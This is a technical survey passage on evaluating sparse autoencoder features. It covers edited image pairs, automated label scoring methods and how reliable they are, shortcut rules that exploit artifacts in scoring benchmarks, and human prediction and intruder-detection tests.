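A paraphrase changes many words, so it is hard to know which change stopped a feature from firing. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, made pairs of images that differ in only one respect. They started with photographs of birds that people had annotated with details such as bill shape and breast pattern. An image model then changed one detail, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, and kept the bird, pose and background the same. For a second set, it removed one kind of object, such as an umbrella, from an ordinary scene. After checks by a classifier and by people, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs remained.

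The researchers used the original photographs to find features whose firing matched each annotation. They allowed up to three features per attribute and counted the attribute as detected if any of them fired. The method picks the best match first, then adds a feature that covers cases still missed, and stops when another feature no longer improves the match. Groups consistently matched the annotations better than single features. With a limit of 20 features, half of the 312 bird attributes needed five or fewer, but many needed several. This agrees with the Arabic result, in which several features shared one concept.

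The edited pairs then tested whether the matched features responded to the attribute itself. For each pair, a group that switched on scored +1, one that switched off scored −1, and one that stayed the same scored 0. The final score is

score = average change when the attribute is added − average change when it is removed

A feature contributes zero, which lowers the score, if it fails to fire when spots appear on the breast or if it was already firing before they appeared. The score therefore doesn't measure sensitivity alone, and the paper doesn't report misses and false alarms separately.

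Larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better but responded less well to the edits. With a fixed budget of active features, the match on bird photographs improved up to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. However, another design held steady on the birds, and the decline was milder with a different image model. All the dictionaries were small, with at most 4,096 features. Still, the results agree in direction with those of Tian and colleagues, who used a different kind of data and a different test.

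The pairs aren't perfect. In a blind recheck of the bird images that the classifier had passed, people rejected about 11% of the edits. Klotz and colleagues also checked features matched to attributes that the edit should not have changed, and on the bird images these features switched on or off in about 21% of cases. They consider that rate low, and it is low enough to rule out purely random responses, but a single pair can't prove that a feature is unreliable.

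### Whether the feature or the label is at fault

A critic could reply that a miss counts against a feature only if the label is right. Suppose the poor detector from the start of this section fires on almost every request about weapons and on no others. Its sensitivity is 10% if the label is "harmful requests", but might be 95% if the label is "requests about weapons". In that case the feature is reliable, and its sensitivity looked low because the reader chose too broad a label.

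The base64 result shows that this objection is sometimes correct. Bricken and colleagues think the correlation of 0.38 is low mostly because their proxy was too broad. It also matched hexadecimal strings, which have a separate feature in the model's dictionary. "Base64 but not hexadecimal" is a natural category, so the low correlation need not mean that the base64 feature is defective.

To test the reply, a reader can compare the misses with the hits, commit to a narrower label that separates them, and then apply that label to new texts. If "requests about weapons" predicts which new requests activate the feature, the original label was too broad. If every label that separates the old hits from the old misses fails on new texts, the feature seems to respond to an arbitrary part of the concept. Without new texts, the reply can't be refuted, because a reader can always add another exception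 to the label.

The people in Tian and colleagues' experiment usually couldn't tell the misses from the real examples, which is evidence that no obvious narrower label would have explained the misses. A subtle one still might, like the "in the" pattern behind feature 1830.

Absorption falls between these explanations. "Words that begin with S, except 'short'" can be an accurate description and pass every test on new text, but no one would guess the exception from the label's meaning. Checking whether another feature fires on the misses can identify such cases. If one does, and its direction overlaps with the first feature's, the dictionary has split the concept between them, and a group of features may detect it reliably.

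The feature's score before the cutoff can also help explain a miss. A score just below the cutoff suggests that the feature tracks the concept and the cutoff caused the miss, while a much lower score suggests that the feature tracks something else.

When two properties usually occur together, paired cases are the most direct test of which one a feature responds to. Klotz and colleagues found a feature that matched the annotation "sports ball", but its four strongest images were all about tennis, and one showed no ball. If removing the ball from a tennis photograph leaves the feature on, the feature responds to tennis. If adding a basketball to a street scene then leaves it off, that miss is a fault in the label.

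The distinction matters less to someone who only wants a detector, because a harmful request is missed whether the feature is unreliable or its label is too broad. But it does affect the fix. A label that is too broad is easy to rewrite, a concept split across several features requires using more of them, and a feature that fires on an arbitrary subset of cases may have to be replaced.

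## Scoring a label by what it predicts

A label that is too broad is easy to rewrite once someone notices the fault, but nobody can check millions of labels by hand. Premise 4 is that the label predicts the feature's activations on unseen text. In the usual automated check, a second language model, the scorer, makes those predictions from the label. Researchers often compare whole dictionaries by their average score.

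### How software writes a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They had GPT-4 write a short explanation of a GPT-2 XL neuron based on passages where the neuron was active. GPT-4 then had to predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. As mentioned earlier, they found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

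Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to sparse autoencoders. Their version has four steps:

1. Run 10 million tokens of text through the model and the autoencoder, and record each feature's activations.
2. For each feature, collect 40 passages on which it fires. Each is 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed.
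3. Show the passages to a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, and ask for a label.
4. Give the label to a scorer along with other passages, some that activate the feature and some that don't, and compare the scorer's answers with the recorded activations.

Writing labels for a million features this way costs about $200. Short passages help keep the price down, but Paulo and colleagues expect that features active over longer contexts will get poor labels.

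The choice of passages also affects the label. Using only the strongest examples often gives a concise, specific label that fits them but misses weaker activations. Random examples give a label that covers more of the range but sometimes fits the strongest activations less well. Taking examples from every tenth of the range can make the label too broad to be useful. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, had reported in July 2024 that labels for GPT-2 features did worse when the language model writing them saw only the strongest examples. Giving the model more information, such as the output tokens a feature promotes, didn't significantly improve the scores, and asking it to reason step by step tended to produce vaguer labels.

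### Simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity

Bills and colleagues used a method called simulation. The scorer reads the label and predicts an activation for every token in a set of passages. The score is the correlation between the true activations a and the predictions p:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

The sums run over all the tokens in all the passages, and ā and p̄ are the averages over those same tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and a score near 0 means they barely track the activations at all. Doubling every prediction doesn't change the score, so the scorer only needs to get the relative strengths right.

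In detection, the scorer answers yes or no for a whole passage: does it activate the feature? The score is often the balanced accuracy,

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating passages accepted + share of other passages rejected)

which is 0.5 for a scorer that guesses or always gives the same answer. EleutherAI used 50 activating passages per feature, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random passages on which the feature was silent.

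In fuzzing, the scorer also answers yes or no, but about particular tokens. Software marks some tokens in each passage, and the scorer says whether they fit the label. The marked tokens are sometimes the ones that activated the feature and sometimes others. A label that names the right word but not the right context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, which is why Paulo and colleagues suggest using both.

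EleutherAI favors yes-or-no questions because a typical feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts, so the main thing to predict is whether it fires at all. These questions are also cheaper. At July 2024 prices, EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini would cost $4,700 by simulation and $125 by detection or fuzzing. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores correlated with the simulation score at 0.61, so the cheaper scores measure something related but not identical.

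A fourth score, purity, comes from FADE, an evaluation framework by Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025). As van der Ben and colleagues describe it, a language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the label on a scale of 0, 1 and 2, much as Claude 3 Opus rated passages for Templeton and colleagues. Software discards the ambiguous 1s and ranks the other passages from highest activation to lowest. At each passage that fits the label, it calculates what share of the passages up to and including that one fit. Purity is the average of those shares. If the first, second and fourth of four passages fit, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and purity is about 0.92. A high value means that unrelated passages don't activate the feature strongly.

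### One label scored by hand

EleutherAI uses the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The invented passages "don't stop now", "she won't stop" and "the bus stop" can show how the scores treat a faulty label. Each word counts as one token, and the activation is 1 on "stop" in the first two passages and 0 everywhere else.

Suppose the label is "the word 'stop'". The scorer predicts 1 on all three stops, so p̄ is 3/9, while ā is 2/9. Because all the values are 0 or 1, the numerator is the number of correct predictions of 1 minus 9 × ā × p̄, which is 2 − 2/3 = 1.33. For the same reason, the two sums in the denominator are 2 − 4/9 = 1.56 and 3 − 1 = 2. The simulation score is therefore 1.33 / √(1.56 × 2), or 0.76. In detection, the scorer accepts both activating passages but also the bus stop passage, so its balanced accuracy is ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5.

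The opposite error is a label that is too narrow, such as "'stop' after 'don't'". It misses the second passage but correctly excludes the third. In the last two columns of the table, "the blue car" replaces "the bus stop".

| Label | Simulation, with "the bus stop" | Detection, with "the bus stop" | Simulation, with "the blue car" | Detection, with "the blue car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.76 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
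| "stop" after "don't" | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Simulation scores the broad label higher when the test includes the bus stop, while detection scores the narrow one higher. If the test includes the blue car instead, both methods give the broad label a perfect score. Fuzzing would also give it a perfect score, because the incorrect marks would be on words such as "now" and "she", which no one would mistake for "stop".

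A broad label loses points only if the test includes a passage that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature, and most random text doesn't contain "stop". EleutherAI therefore considers these methods biased towards recall. The methods check whether the label covers the text that activates the feature, but they are weak at checking whether it also covers text that doesn't.

### How the test passages can flatter a label

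Top examples cause a similar problem on the activating side. Take the invented bridge feature from earlier, for which only the 300 strongest of 10,000 activations are about the bridge. Suppose that none of the non-activating passages mentions the bridge. Then the balanced accuracy of the label "the bridge" depends entirely on which activating passages the test uses:

| Activating passages in the test | Share about the bridge | Balanced accuracy |
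|---|---|---|
| The strongest | 100% | 1.00 |
| Equal numbers from the five activation intervals | 40% | 0.70 |
| Random activations | 3% | 0.515 |

All three scores are correct for the passages they use, but the first hides the label's failure on weaker activations.

Simulation tests usually mix the strongest passages with random ones. Paulo and colleagues note that this introduces bias, and that researchers accept it because scoring hundreds of passages per feature would be expensive. The mixture also lets a scorer do well without identifying which tokens matter. In the bus stop example, predicting 1 for every word of the first two passages and 0 for every word of the third gives a correlation of 0.38, although these predictions don't distinguish "stop" from the words around it.

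The same thing happens in OpenAI's published data. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, a single-author preprint, tested a rule on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest passages first, and the rule predicts 1 for every token in those five and 0 for everything else. It scored 0.227 on average, while GPT-4's predictions from the labels scored 0.160. A rule that knew each passage's true average activation would score 0.288, the highest score possible without telling tokens within a passage apart. On this test, then, telling strong passages from random ones scores higher than GPT-4 did from reading the labels. This isn't evidence that GPT-4 cheated, because Chen thought of the 1-or-0 rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 never saw the order of the files.

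Passages that don't activate the feature can inflate a label's score just as much. The poor detector of harmful requests described earlier had a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 10%. A scorer that follows the label "harmful requests" accepts 95% of the requests that activate the feature and rejects 99.8% of the rest, because so few of those are harmful. Balanced accuracy is therefore 0.97. A test with 20 random non-activating requests would include a harmful one only about 3% of the time. This may be why some labels in Tian and colleagues' study scored above 0.9 even though their features didn't fire on any of the newly written texts.

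One way to expose this problem is to have a language model write passages that fit the label, then score the label by how many of them activate the feature. EleutherAI tried this on about 300 labels, with ten passages each, and for a significant fraction of the labels, none of the passages activated the feature. The label may leave out some context, the feature may not activate in every case the label describes, or the language model may write poor examples.

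### What a good or bad score can mean

A score depends on the label, the feature and the scorer, and it doesn't show which of them caused a bad result. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, object to judging autoencoders by label scores for this reason. A low score may come from a feature with no coherent pattern, or from a clear feature with a poor label. The pattern might also be easy to recognise but hard to put into one sentence. The number of examples and their formatting can affect the score too. EleutherAI found that using language models of different sizes as scorers produced different, though correlated, scores for the same labels.

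High scores are also hard to interpret. In DECODE, a rule based partly on label scores accepted most of the features that people judged to be noise. The same scoring methods also give good scores to features from untrained networks, which a later section discusses.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's neuron labels by counting errors in both directions and by replacing the neuron's value, as described earlier. Even the labels with the highest simulation scores had many errors and little causal relevance. Paulo and colleagues cite this as evidence that the usual scores don't show how well a label predicts the effect of an intervention. A later section describes the separate score they developed for labels, which is based on a feature's effect on the output.

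### Scoring the same features again

If a score measures something about a feature, the same feature should get about the same score when someone repeats the test. Van der Ben and colleagues checked this on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They compared four corpora, two language models for writing labels, and four wordings of each label. They also drew ten passages at random from a feature's 100 strongest, five times, and generated a new label from each draw. They used Gemini Flash for all the scoring.

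They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation,

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

which is 1 if every feature keeps its score and near 0 if a feature's score changes as much between repetitions as it differs from other features' scores. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
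|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Label-writing model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The researchers treat anything below 0.5 as poor. By that standard, none of the scores is reliable when the corpus or the draw changes. Simulation and detection do hold up well when only the wording changes, which suggests that they respond to what the label means. Fuzzing doesn't, and the researchers advise against relying on it alone. (Gemini Flash also wrote the new wordings, but the pattern was similar when GPT-4o mini wrote them.)

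These choices together affected scores more than the design of the autoencoder did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the paper's main text attributes 59% of the variance to the draw and less than 7% to the design. Its detailed table gives 50% and 2%, which doesn't match the text but supports the same conclusion. The largest difference between two designs on that model was 0.44 standard deviations, for simulation, and those two designs scored almost the same on fuzzing. A paper that ranks two designs using one corpus, one draw and one kind of score could easily get a different ranking with other choices.

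Rankings of individual features were also unstable. Two random lists of ten, drawn from the roughly 240 features in this test, would share 0.4 features on average. When the researchers compared the ten features with the best simulation scores in different draws, the overlap was 0.82 times that chance level. For fuzzing, it was about six times chance, or roughly two features out of ten. Someone who picks the ten best-scoring features for closer study would therefore probably pick almost entirely different ones with another draw.

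The draw results need some caution, though. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score over all features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another, and the five draws had the same order by average score on Apertus-8B. If the draws differed only in which passages each feature got, averaging over more than 150 features would cancel out nearly all of the variation. Something must have shifted the scores of every feature in a draw, perhaps a shared random seed that put the passages in the same order for every feature. The simulation prompt printed in the paper also calls for one number per passage instead of one per token, so the results may not apply to simulation as Bills and colleagues defined it. The top-ten lists are better evidence of instability, because raising or lowering every feature's score equally wouldn't change the ranking.

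A label's simulation score can change even when the wording stays almost the same. In all five draws, feature 2208 in Pythia-160M got a label about algebraic equations and mathematical expressions, in nearly identical words. Its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time.

Very different labels for the same feature can also all score well. Feature 63699 in Apertus-8B got a label about headings and titles from the Pile, physical properties and processes from C4, the attribution of statements from Wikipedia, and assembly code from GitHub. Their simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82. An automatic measure of similarity rated the four labels as close to each other (0.84 out of 1), which few human readers would. This supports the earlier doubt about using such measures to conclude that labels keep their meaning across corpora. A good score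 on one corpus also can't establish that the label is the feature's meaning, because a very different label may score just as well on another corpus.

Van der Ben and colleagues point out that the study is about reliability, not validity. A repeatable score could still measure the wrong thing. But if a score changes this much for reasons unrelated to the feature, it isn't a sound basis for saying that one feature is clearer than another. Testing each label on more passages would probably reduce this variation, since the study used only ten activating passages per feature.

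### A rule that never reads the label

Chen asked how well a rule could do on Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests without using the label or the text. A typical test has 20 activating passages and five others. The activating passages are 17-token crops centred on the token with the strongest activation, so that token was the ninth in 91.3% of them, and it was almost always marked. In the other passages, software places the marks with a random-number generator that restarts from the same seed each time, so the marks fall in the same places and almost never on the ninth token.

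The rule is to answer "yes" if the ninth token has a mark and "no" otherwise. On 1,001 stored tests of 500 GPT-2 Small features, its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the labels.

Neuronpedia didn't save which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code, and had to infer which version and seed Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in the non-activating passages fell at random instead, about 3.6 of the 17 tokens would have one, and the rule would wrongly accept about a fifth of those passages. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.880, and it would beat the language models on 523 of the 1,001 tests, which isn't significantly more than half.

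A second rule, which only counts the marks in a passage, scored 0.969. Activating passages had 1.9 marks on average and the others had 3.6. This score still depends on the reconstructed marking procedure but not on the seed, so the evidence for some shortcut is stronger than the evidence for the exact figure of 0.979.

Changing the crop doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Newer Neuronpedia tests for Gemma 2 2B use 127-token passages with the peak anywhere. The ninth-token rule no longer works there, and its equivalent for the centre token scores only 0.552. But counting marks scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models, though this is based on just 27 tests of 12 features. Delphi, the current version of EleutherAI's software, always marks the same position in non-activating passages, so a rule that checks this position scores 0.978. Chen also found that, for every feature,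 the language model had already been given ten of Delphi's 50 activating test passages when it wrote the label, so those ten can't test how well the label predicts unseen text.

A scorer doesn't necessarily use a shortcut that is available to it. If the language models had relied on the ninth token, they should have rejected activating passages in which it had no mark, but they accepted nine or ten of the 11. They also rejected all five non-activating passages that had a mark there. These are far too few passages to rule out some use of the cue, and the models tended to score higher on features for which counting marks worked well.

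Chen also planned in advance to test whether the cue changes which features score best. Jev, a commercial model that chooses from listed answers instead of writing text, scored 49 features by simulation on the centred crops and on passages cut at random positions. The average score fell from 0.478 on the centred crops to 0.331 on the random passages, though the two sets also differed in length and composition. The features ranked in a broadly similar order on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and the test didn't show that the cue had reordered them.

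That is partly reassuring for anyone who uses stored scores to find promising features. The test covered only one scorer and one dictionary, and used simulation scores instead of fuzzing scores. When Chen tried the test on invented rankings, it detected harm only once the shape of the crops made up at least 60% of the score, so it could have missed a smaller effect. A model trained on these data may well learn the shortcut. A small model trained on the centred crops scored 63% lower on randomly cut passages, and a version trained without any labels reached 83% of the full model's score on the crops.

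### Making the scores more informative

The simplest remedy is to repeat the test with shuffled labels, so that the scorer gets another feature's label. If the score barely drops, it can't have depended much on the label. On randomly cut passages, Jev's average simulation score was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B's average fell from 0.194 to 0.019, so both must have used information from the labels.

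Chen recommends also reporting the best score that a label-free rule achieves on the same passages. A fuzzing score of 0.84 looks good compared with 0.5, the score for guessing, but not if a label-free rule scores 0.97. The label-free score is a more realistic baseline for that test, though it only accounts for the shortcuts someone thought to try.

The next step is to remove the cues. Cutting passages at random positions removes the one given by the position of the peak. The best single position, chosen with hindsight, scored only 0.015 on the randomly cut passages. For GPT-2 Small, the passages have to begin with the special token that marks the start of a text. Without it, recalculated activations hardly matched Neuronpedia's (a median correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.98 with the token).

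For fuzzing, the marks in both kinds of passage should follow the same pattern. For instance, each non-activating passage could copy the positions of the marks from a randomly chosen activating one. Chen proves that a rule based only on the marks has a balanced accuracy of at most

½ × (1 + D)

where D measures how far the patterns of marks differ between the two kinds of passage. D is 0 if the patterns are equally likely in both and 1 if they never overlap, so matching them brings the limit down to 0.5. The preprint derives this repair but doesn't test it. Detection avoids the problem altogether, since its passages have no marks.

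None of these steps makes the non-activating passages harder to tell from activating ones, so a label that is too broad would still pass. EleutherAI suggests taking the non-activating passages from texts that activate similar features. For the label "stop", these might well include passages about bus stops. Its first version of this method didn't fully account for features that fire on the same text, so a passage meant as a counterexample could activate the feature being tested.

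Using several scores also helps, because they miss different errors. FADE does this, aiming to separate the ways a label can fail. For the "stop" feature, testing new passages written from the label would probably expose the broad label, while detection across the full range of activations would expose the narrow one. Averaging the scores would hide whether a label was too broad or too narrow.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose repeating the evaluation, preferably with new random draws, before drawing conclusions from it. They suggest an intraclass correlation of at least 0.5 and an overlap between top lists of at least twice that expected by chance. Their reporting checklist includes the corpus, how many activating examples the test used and how it selected them, the number of draws, the model that wrote the labels, and at least one measure of stability. It leaves out the model that did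 the scoring, the source of the non-activating passages, and how the software cropped and marked the text. Readers need those details too, because each can raise a score without improving the label.

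## Tests with people and tests without labels

A low label score can come from a bad label even when the examples show a clear pattern. Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving the label out. A viewer looks at the examples, forms an idea of the pattern, and uses it to judge new texts or images. Premise 4 is then the claim that the viewer's idea predicts the feature's activations, even if the viewer can't put it into words.

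In a prediction test, a judge chooses between options, and the choice is checked against the feature's recorded activations. A coherence rating also needs no label, but it only records how strongly the examples seem to the judge to share a theme.

A coherence rating depends only on whether the judge can think of a theme for the texts on the page, so it can be high even when the theme is wrong. Suppose a feature responds to times of day, and its page shows a timetable for a ferry that leaves at 9:15, a recipe for soup that the cook should start at noon, a report of a pipe that burst at 6 a.m. and an advert for swimming lessons that begin at five. All four texts involve water, so a judge might rate them 4 out of 5 for coherence. If the judge then had to predict which of two new sentences would activate the feature, "Heavy rain ruined the picnic" or "The film starts at half past eight", they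 would wrongly pick the one about rain.

### Coherence ratings

Bricken and colleagues used a rating of this kind in 2023 to compare features with neurons. One of them read examples from across the activation range without knowing whether they came from a feature or a neuron. The rubric gave up to 14 points for the rater's confidence in an explanation, how well the activations and the promoted output tokens fitted it, and how specific the explanation was. The median feature scored 12, and the median neuron scored 0.

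The blinding makes this good evidence that the features' examples had more in common than the neurons' did, because a rater who could find an explanation for anything would have found explanations for the neurons too. The output tokens are also a partial check, since they come from the weights and not from the examples. But a score of 12 still means that one careful reader found a convincing explanation, and the rubric didn't test that explanation on new text.

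Two papers from 2026 used language models instead of human raters. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) tested a design that saves storage by allowing each feature's direction only a few nonzero entries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rated the coherence of 25 features per design from 1 to 5, without knowing which design each feature came from. Features from the standard autoencoder averaged 3.59, compared with 3.72 for a version with 200 nonzero entries per feature and 2.83 for a version with seven.

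The drop at seven entries shows that the judges found some sets of examples more convincing than others. The other two designs were statistically indistinguishable, but with margins of about 0.19 on each average, 25 features are too few to detect a difference much smaller than half a point. The two judges ranked the features similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.74. This suggests the ratings are consistent, but two language models trained on much the same text may find the same wrong explanation plausible.

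In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate 100 random features per method from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations were. Their autoencoder, which learns from whichever layer matters most for predicting the next token, scored 4.44, compared with 4.15 to 4.25 for three other methods. Every method scored above 4, which left little room on the scale to separate them. The same kind of standard autoencoder scored 3.59 in one paper and 4.15 in the other, but the papers used different language models and rubrics, so the gap doesn't show which features are clearer.

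Zeng and colleagues also report that their method found 5,319 "interpretable features", compared with 2,916 for a standard autoencoder. They counted a feature if its activation exceeded 15 and it had at least four active contexts. This rule doesn't require the contexts to share a theme, so the count measures how many features fire strongly and repeatedly. The ratings are better evidence of coherence, but neither the ratings nor the count shows whether a reader could predict where a feature will fire next.

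### Predicting which image activates a unit

Researchers had been running prediction tests on image networks for several years by then. Much of this work studied feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that software makes for a single unit. The software usually starts from random noise and keeps changing the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Supporters hoped that these images would isolate what a unit responds to, whereas photographs usually contain many things at once, such as a dog's eye and the rest of the dog.

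Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested that hope in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for one unit, either synthetic images or, as the intended baseline, photographs. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing.

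These results were encouraging for the use of top examples, but the choice was fairly easy. One photograph activated the unit strongly and the other weakly, so a rough idea of the theme was often enough to choose correctly. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues made the task more precise in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more.

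Fifty online participants took part in each of five conditions. Four groups saw nine reference images, which were synthetic, photographic, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The fifth group saw no references. Accuracy was 66 to 68% with each kind of reference and 60% without any. A simple rule of choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden gave about 63%, and so did a rule of choosing the copy whose patch covered the plainer area.

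The examples added only about seven percentage points to what people could work out from the test image alone. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because two of the researchers did the task and scored only 1 to 6 points higher. The fixed square is a more serious limitation. It may cover only part of what matters, so even someone who understood the unit perfectly could find the choice difficult. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two copies' activations differed more.

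### Larger networks and less extreme images

Larger networks could plausibly be easier to interpret, since they have more units to divide their concepts among. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel again used the task of choosing between two photographs, this time to test 767 units from nine networks. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly.

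With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for all nine networks. They ranged in size from GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to a network with 89 million. Two had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Neither larger size nor more training images made units easier to interpret, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Synthetic references were less helpful than photographs for every network.

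For two of the networks, the researchers then kept the same reference images but used less extreme test images. They first took test images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply, to near chance with synthetic references, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that people understood well in the easy version were not necessarily well understood in the harder ones.

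In a collection of 1.3 million images, about 13,000 activate a unit more strongly than an image at the 99th percentile does. The nine images on display come from the very top of that range. The researchers found that activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak at the top. This suggests that the strongest images are not a separate group with its own cause, which would have made the harder test unfair. The result is therefore good evidence that people who have seen only top examples are much worse at predicting a unit's more ordinary activations.

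Synthetic images can also mislead. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) altered a network so that its visualisations showed unrelated pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while its classifications of photographs hardly changed. They also tested an ordinary network. In about the first two-thirds of its layers, activations from the synthetic image for a class were no more similar to those from photographs of that class than activations from photographs of other classes were. They recommend using synthetic images to explore ideas rather than confirm them, and showing photographs alongside, though they note that someone could manipulate those as well.

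### Finding the text that doesn't belong

For text, Paulo and Belrose use a task called intruder detection. The judge sees five short texts, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick out the intruder, which activates other features but not this one. Software highlights the active tokens in the four texts and random tokens in the intruder. A judge who guessed would be right 20% of the time.

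Here is an invented item for the feature from the previous section that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", with the highlighted words in italics:

1. My neighbours won't *stop* drilling on Sundays
2. If you like the book, don't *stop* at chapter three
3. The committee approved *the* budget on Tuesday
4. She won't *stop* until the shelf is level
5. Please don't *stop* the music yet

The intruder is the third text. A viewer can spot it without describing the pattern, which helps with features that are easy to recognise but hard to name.

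The viewer doesn't need to understand the pattern fully either. Anyone who notices the word "stop" will get this item right, including someone who would wrongly expect the feature to fire on "bus stop". If the third text were "We got off at the last *stop* and walked", only a viewer who had noticed the negation would have a good reason to choose it. Random intruders will rarely be that similar to the real examples, so intruder detection, like the usual label scores, is poor at revealing when a viewer's idea of the feature is too broad.

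Judges may also get a clue from the highlighting. A random highlight can land on a word like "the" or on a fragment of a word, and a judge might choose that text because the highlight looks odd. The software matches the number of highlighted tokens to the average for the real examples, but not their positions or the kinds of words highlighted.

The researchers themselves served as the human judges. They tested 56 features from four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters, and picked the intruder 65% of the time. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The scores for single features are rough because each feature had only about 10 to 20 items. With ten items, a feature with a true accuracy of 65% could easily score from 50 to 80%.

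Raw accuracy isn't comparable between a choice of two and a choice of five. One common correction assumes that the judge either knows the answer or guesses at random:

share known = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

| Task | Study | Accuracy | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the stronger photograph, with photographs as references | Borowski and colleagues | 92% | 84% |
| The same, with synthetic references | Borowski and colleagues | 82% | 64% |
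| Pick the stronger photograph, nine networks | Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | about 80% | about 60% |
| Pick the stronger covered copy, with references | Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 | 66–68% | 32–36% |
| The same, without references | Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 | 60% | 20% |
| Find the intruder, all activation strengths | Paulo and Belrose | 65% | 56% |

The comparison is only approximate, because the studies used different units and people, and a judge can also have partial knowledge. Still, people could often tell which photograph a unit responded to more strongly. They did much worse with the covered copies, where they had to tell which part of the photograph mattered, and someone writing a label usually needs to know that.

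### Whether models can stand in for people

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same intruder task, and its scores for the 56 features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. This is about as close as the agreement between two people, whose scores correlated at 0.87, though on only 40 features with three to five items each. The people usually scored higher than Claude, so there was little sign that it relied on patterns too convoluted for a person to notice. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, was right only 27% of the time and is of little use as a judge.

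This is good evidence that a strong model can replace a person on this task. It doesn't extend to coherence ratings, which have no right answers, so agreement could mean that the model and the person find the same explanations appealing. The human evidence is also limited because the people who did the task had designed it.

Agreement with the label-based scores was weaker: human intruder accuracy correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing and 0.50 with detection. The correlation with fuzzing is probably higher partly because fuzzing and intruder detection both highlight tokens, while detection tests whole passages. At 0.50, intruder accuracy and detection scores share only a quarter of their variance. Some of the rest must be noise from the small number of items, and some probably comes from features with a clear pattern but a poor label. The correlations can't separate these causes, but a follow-up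 test could take features with high intruder scores and low detection scores and check whether a better label raises their detection scores.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a judge that needs less compute, an embedding model with 22 million parameters that turns each passage into a list of numbers. It measures whether a new activating passage lies closer to known activating passages than to other passages. For most activation strengths it did little better than guessing, and its scores correlated at 0.48 with human accuracy. They suspect that the model's output reflects the whole passage and depends little on the highlighted token. The general subject of a passage evidently doesn't predict activation well for many features.

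### Intruders among weaker activations

In each intruder item, all four activating texts come from the same tenth of the feature's activations, so accuracy can be compared between strong and weak activations. People averaged 78% accuracy on the strongest groups, compared with 65% overall. Accuracy differed by as much as 20 percentage points between the strongest and weakest tenths, but it was still well above chance on the weakest. For the clearest features, it stayed above 75% at low activations.

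Weak activations therefore aren't just noise for most of these features. However, above-chance accuracy shows only that the four weak examples resemble each other more than they resemble the intruder, not that they have the same pattern as the strong examples. If a feature fired strongly on bridges and weakly on ferries, a viewer could find the intruder in either group.

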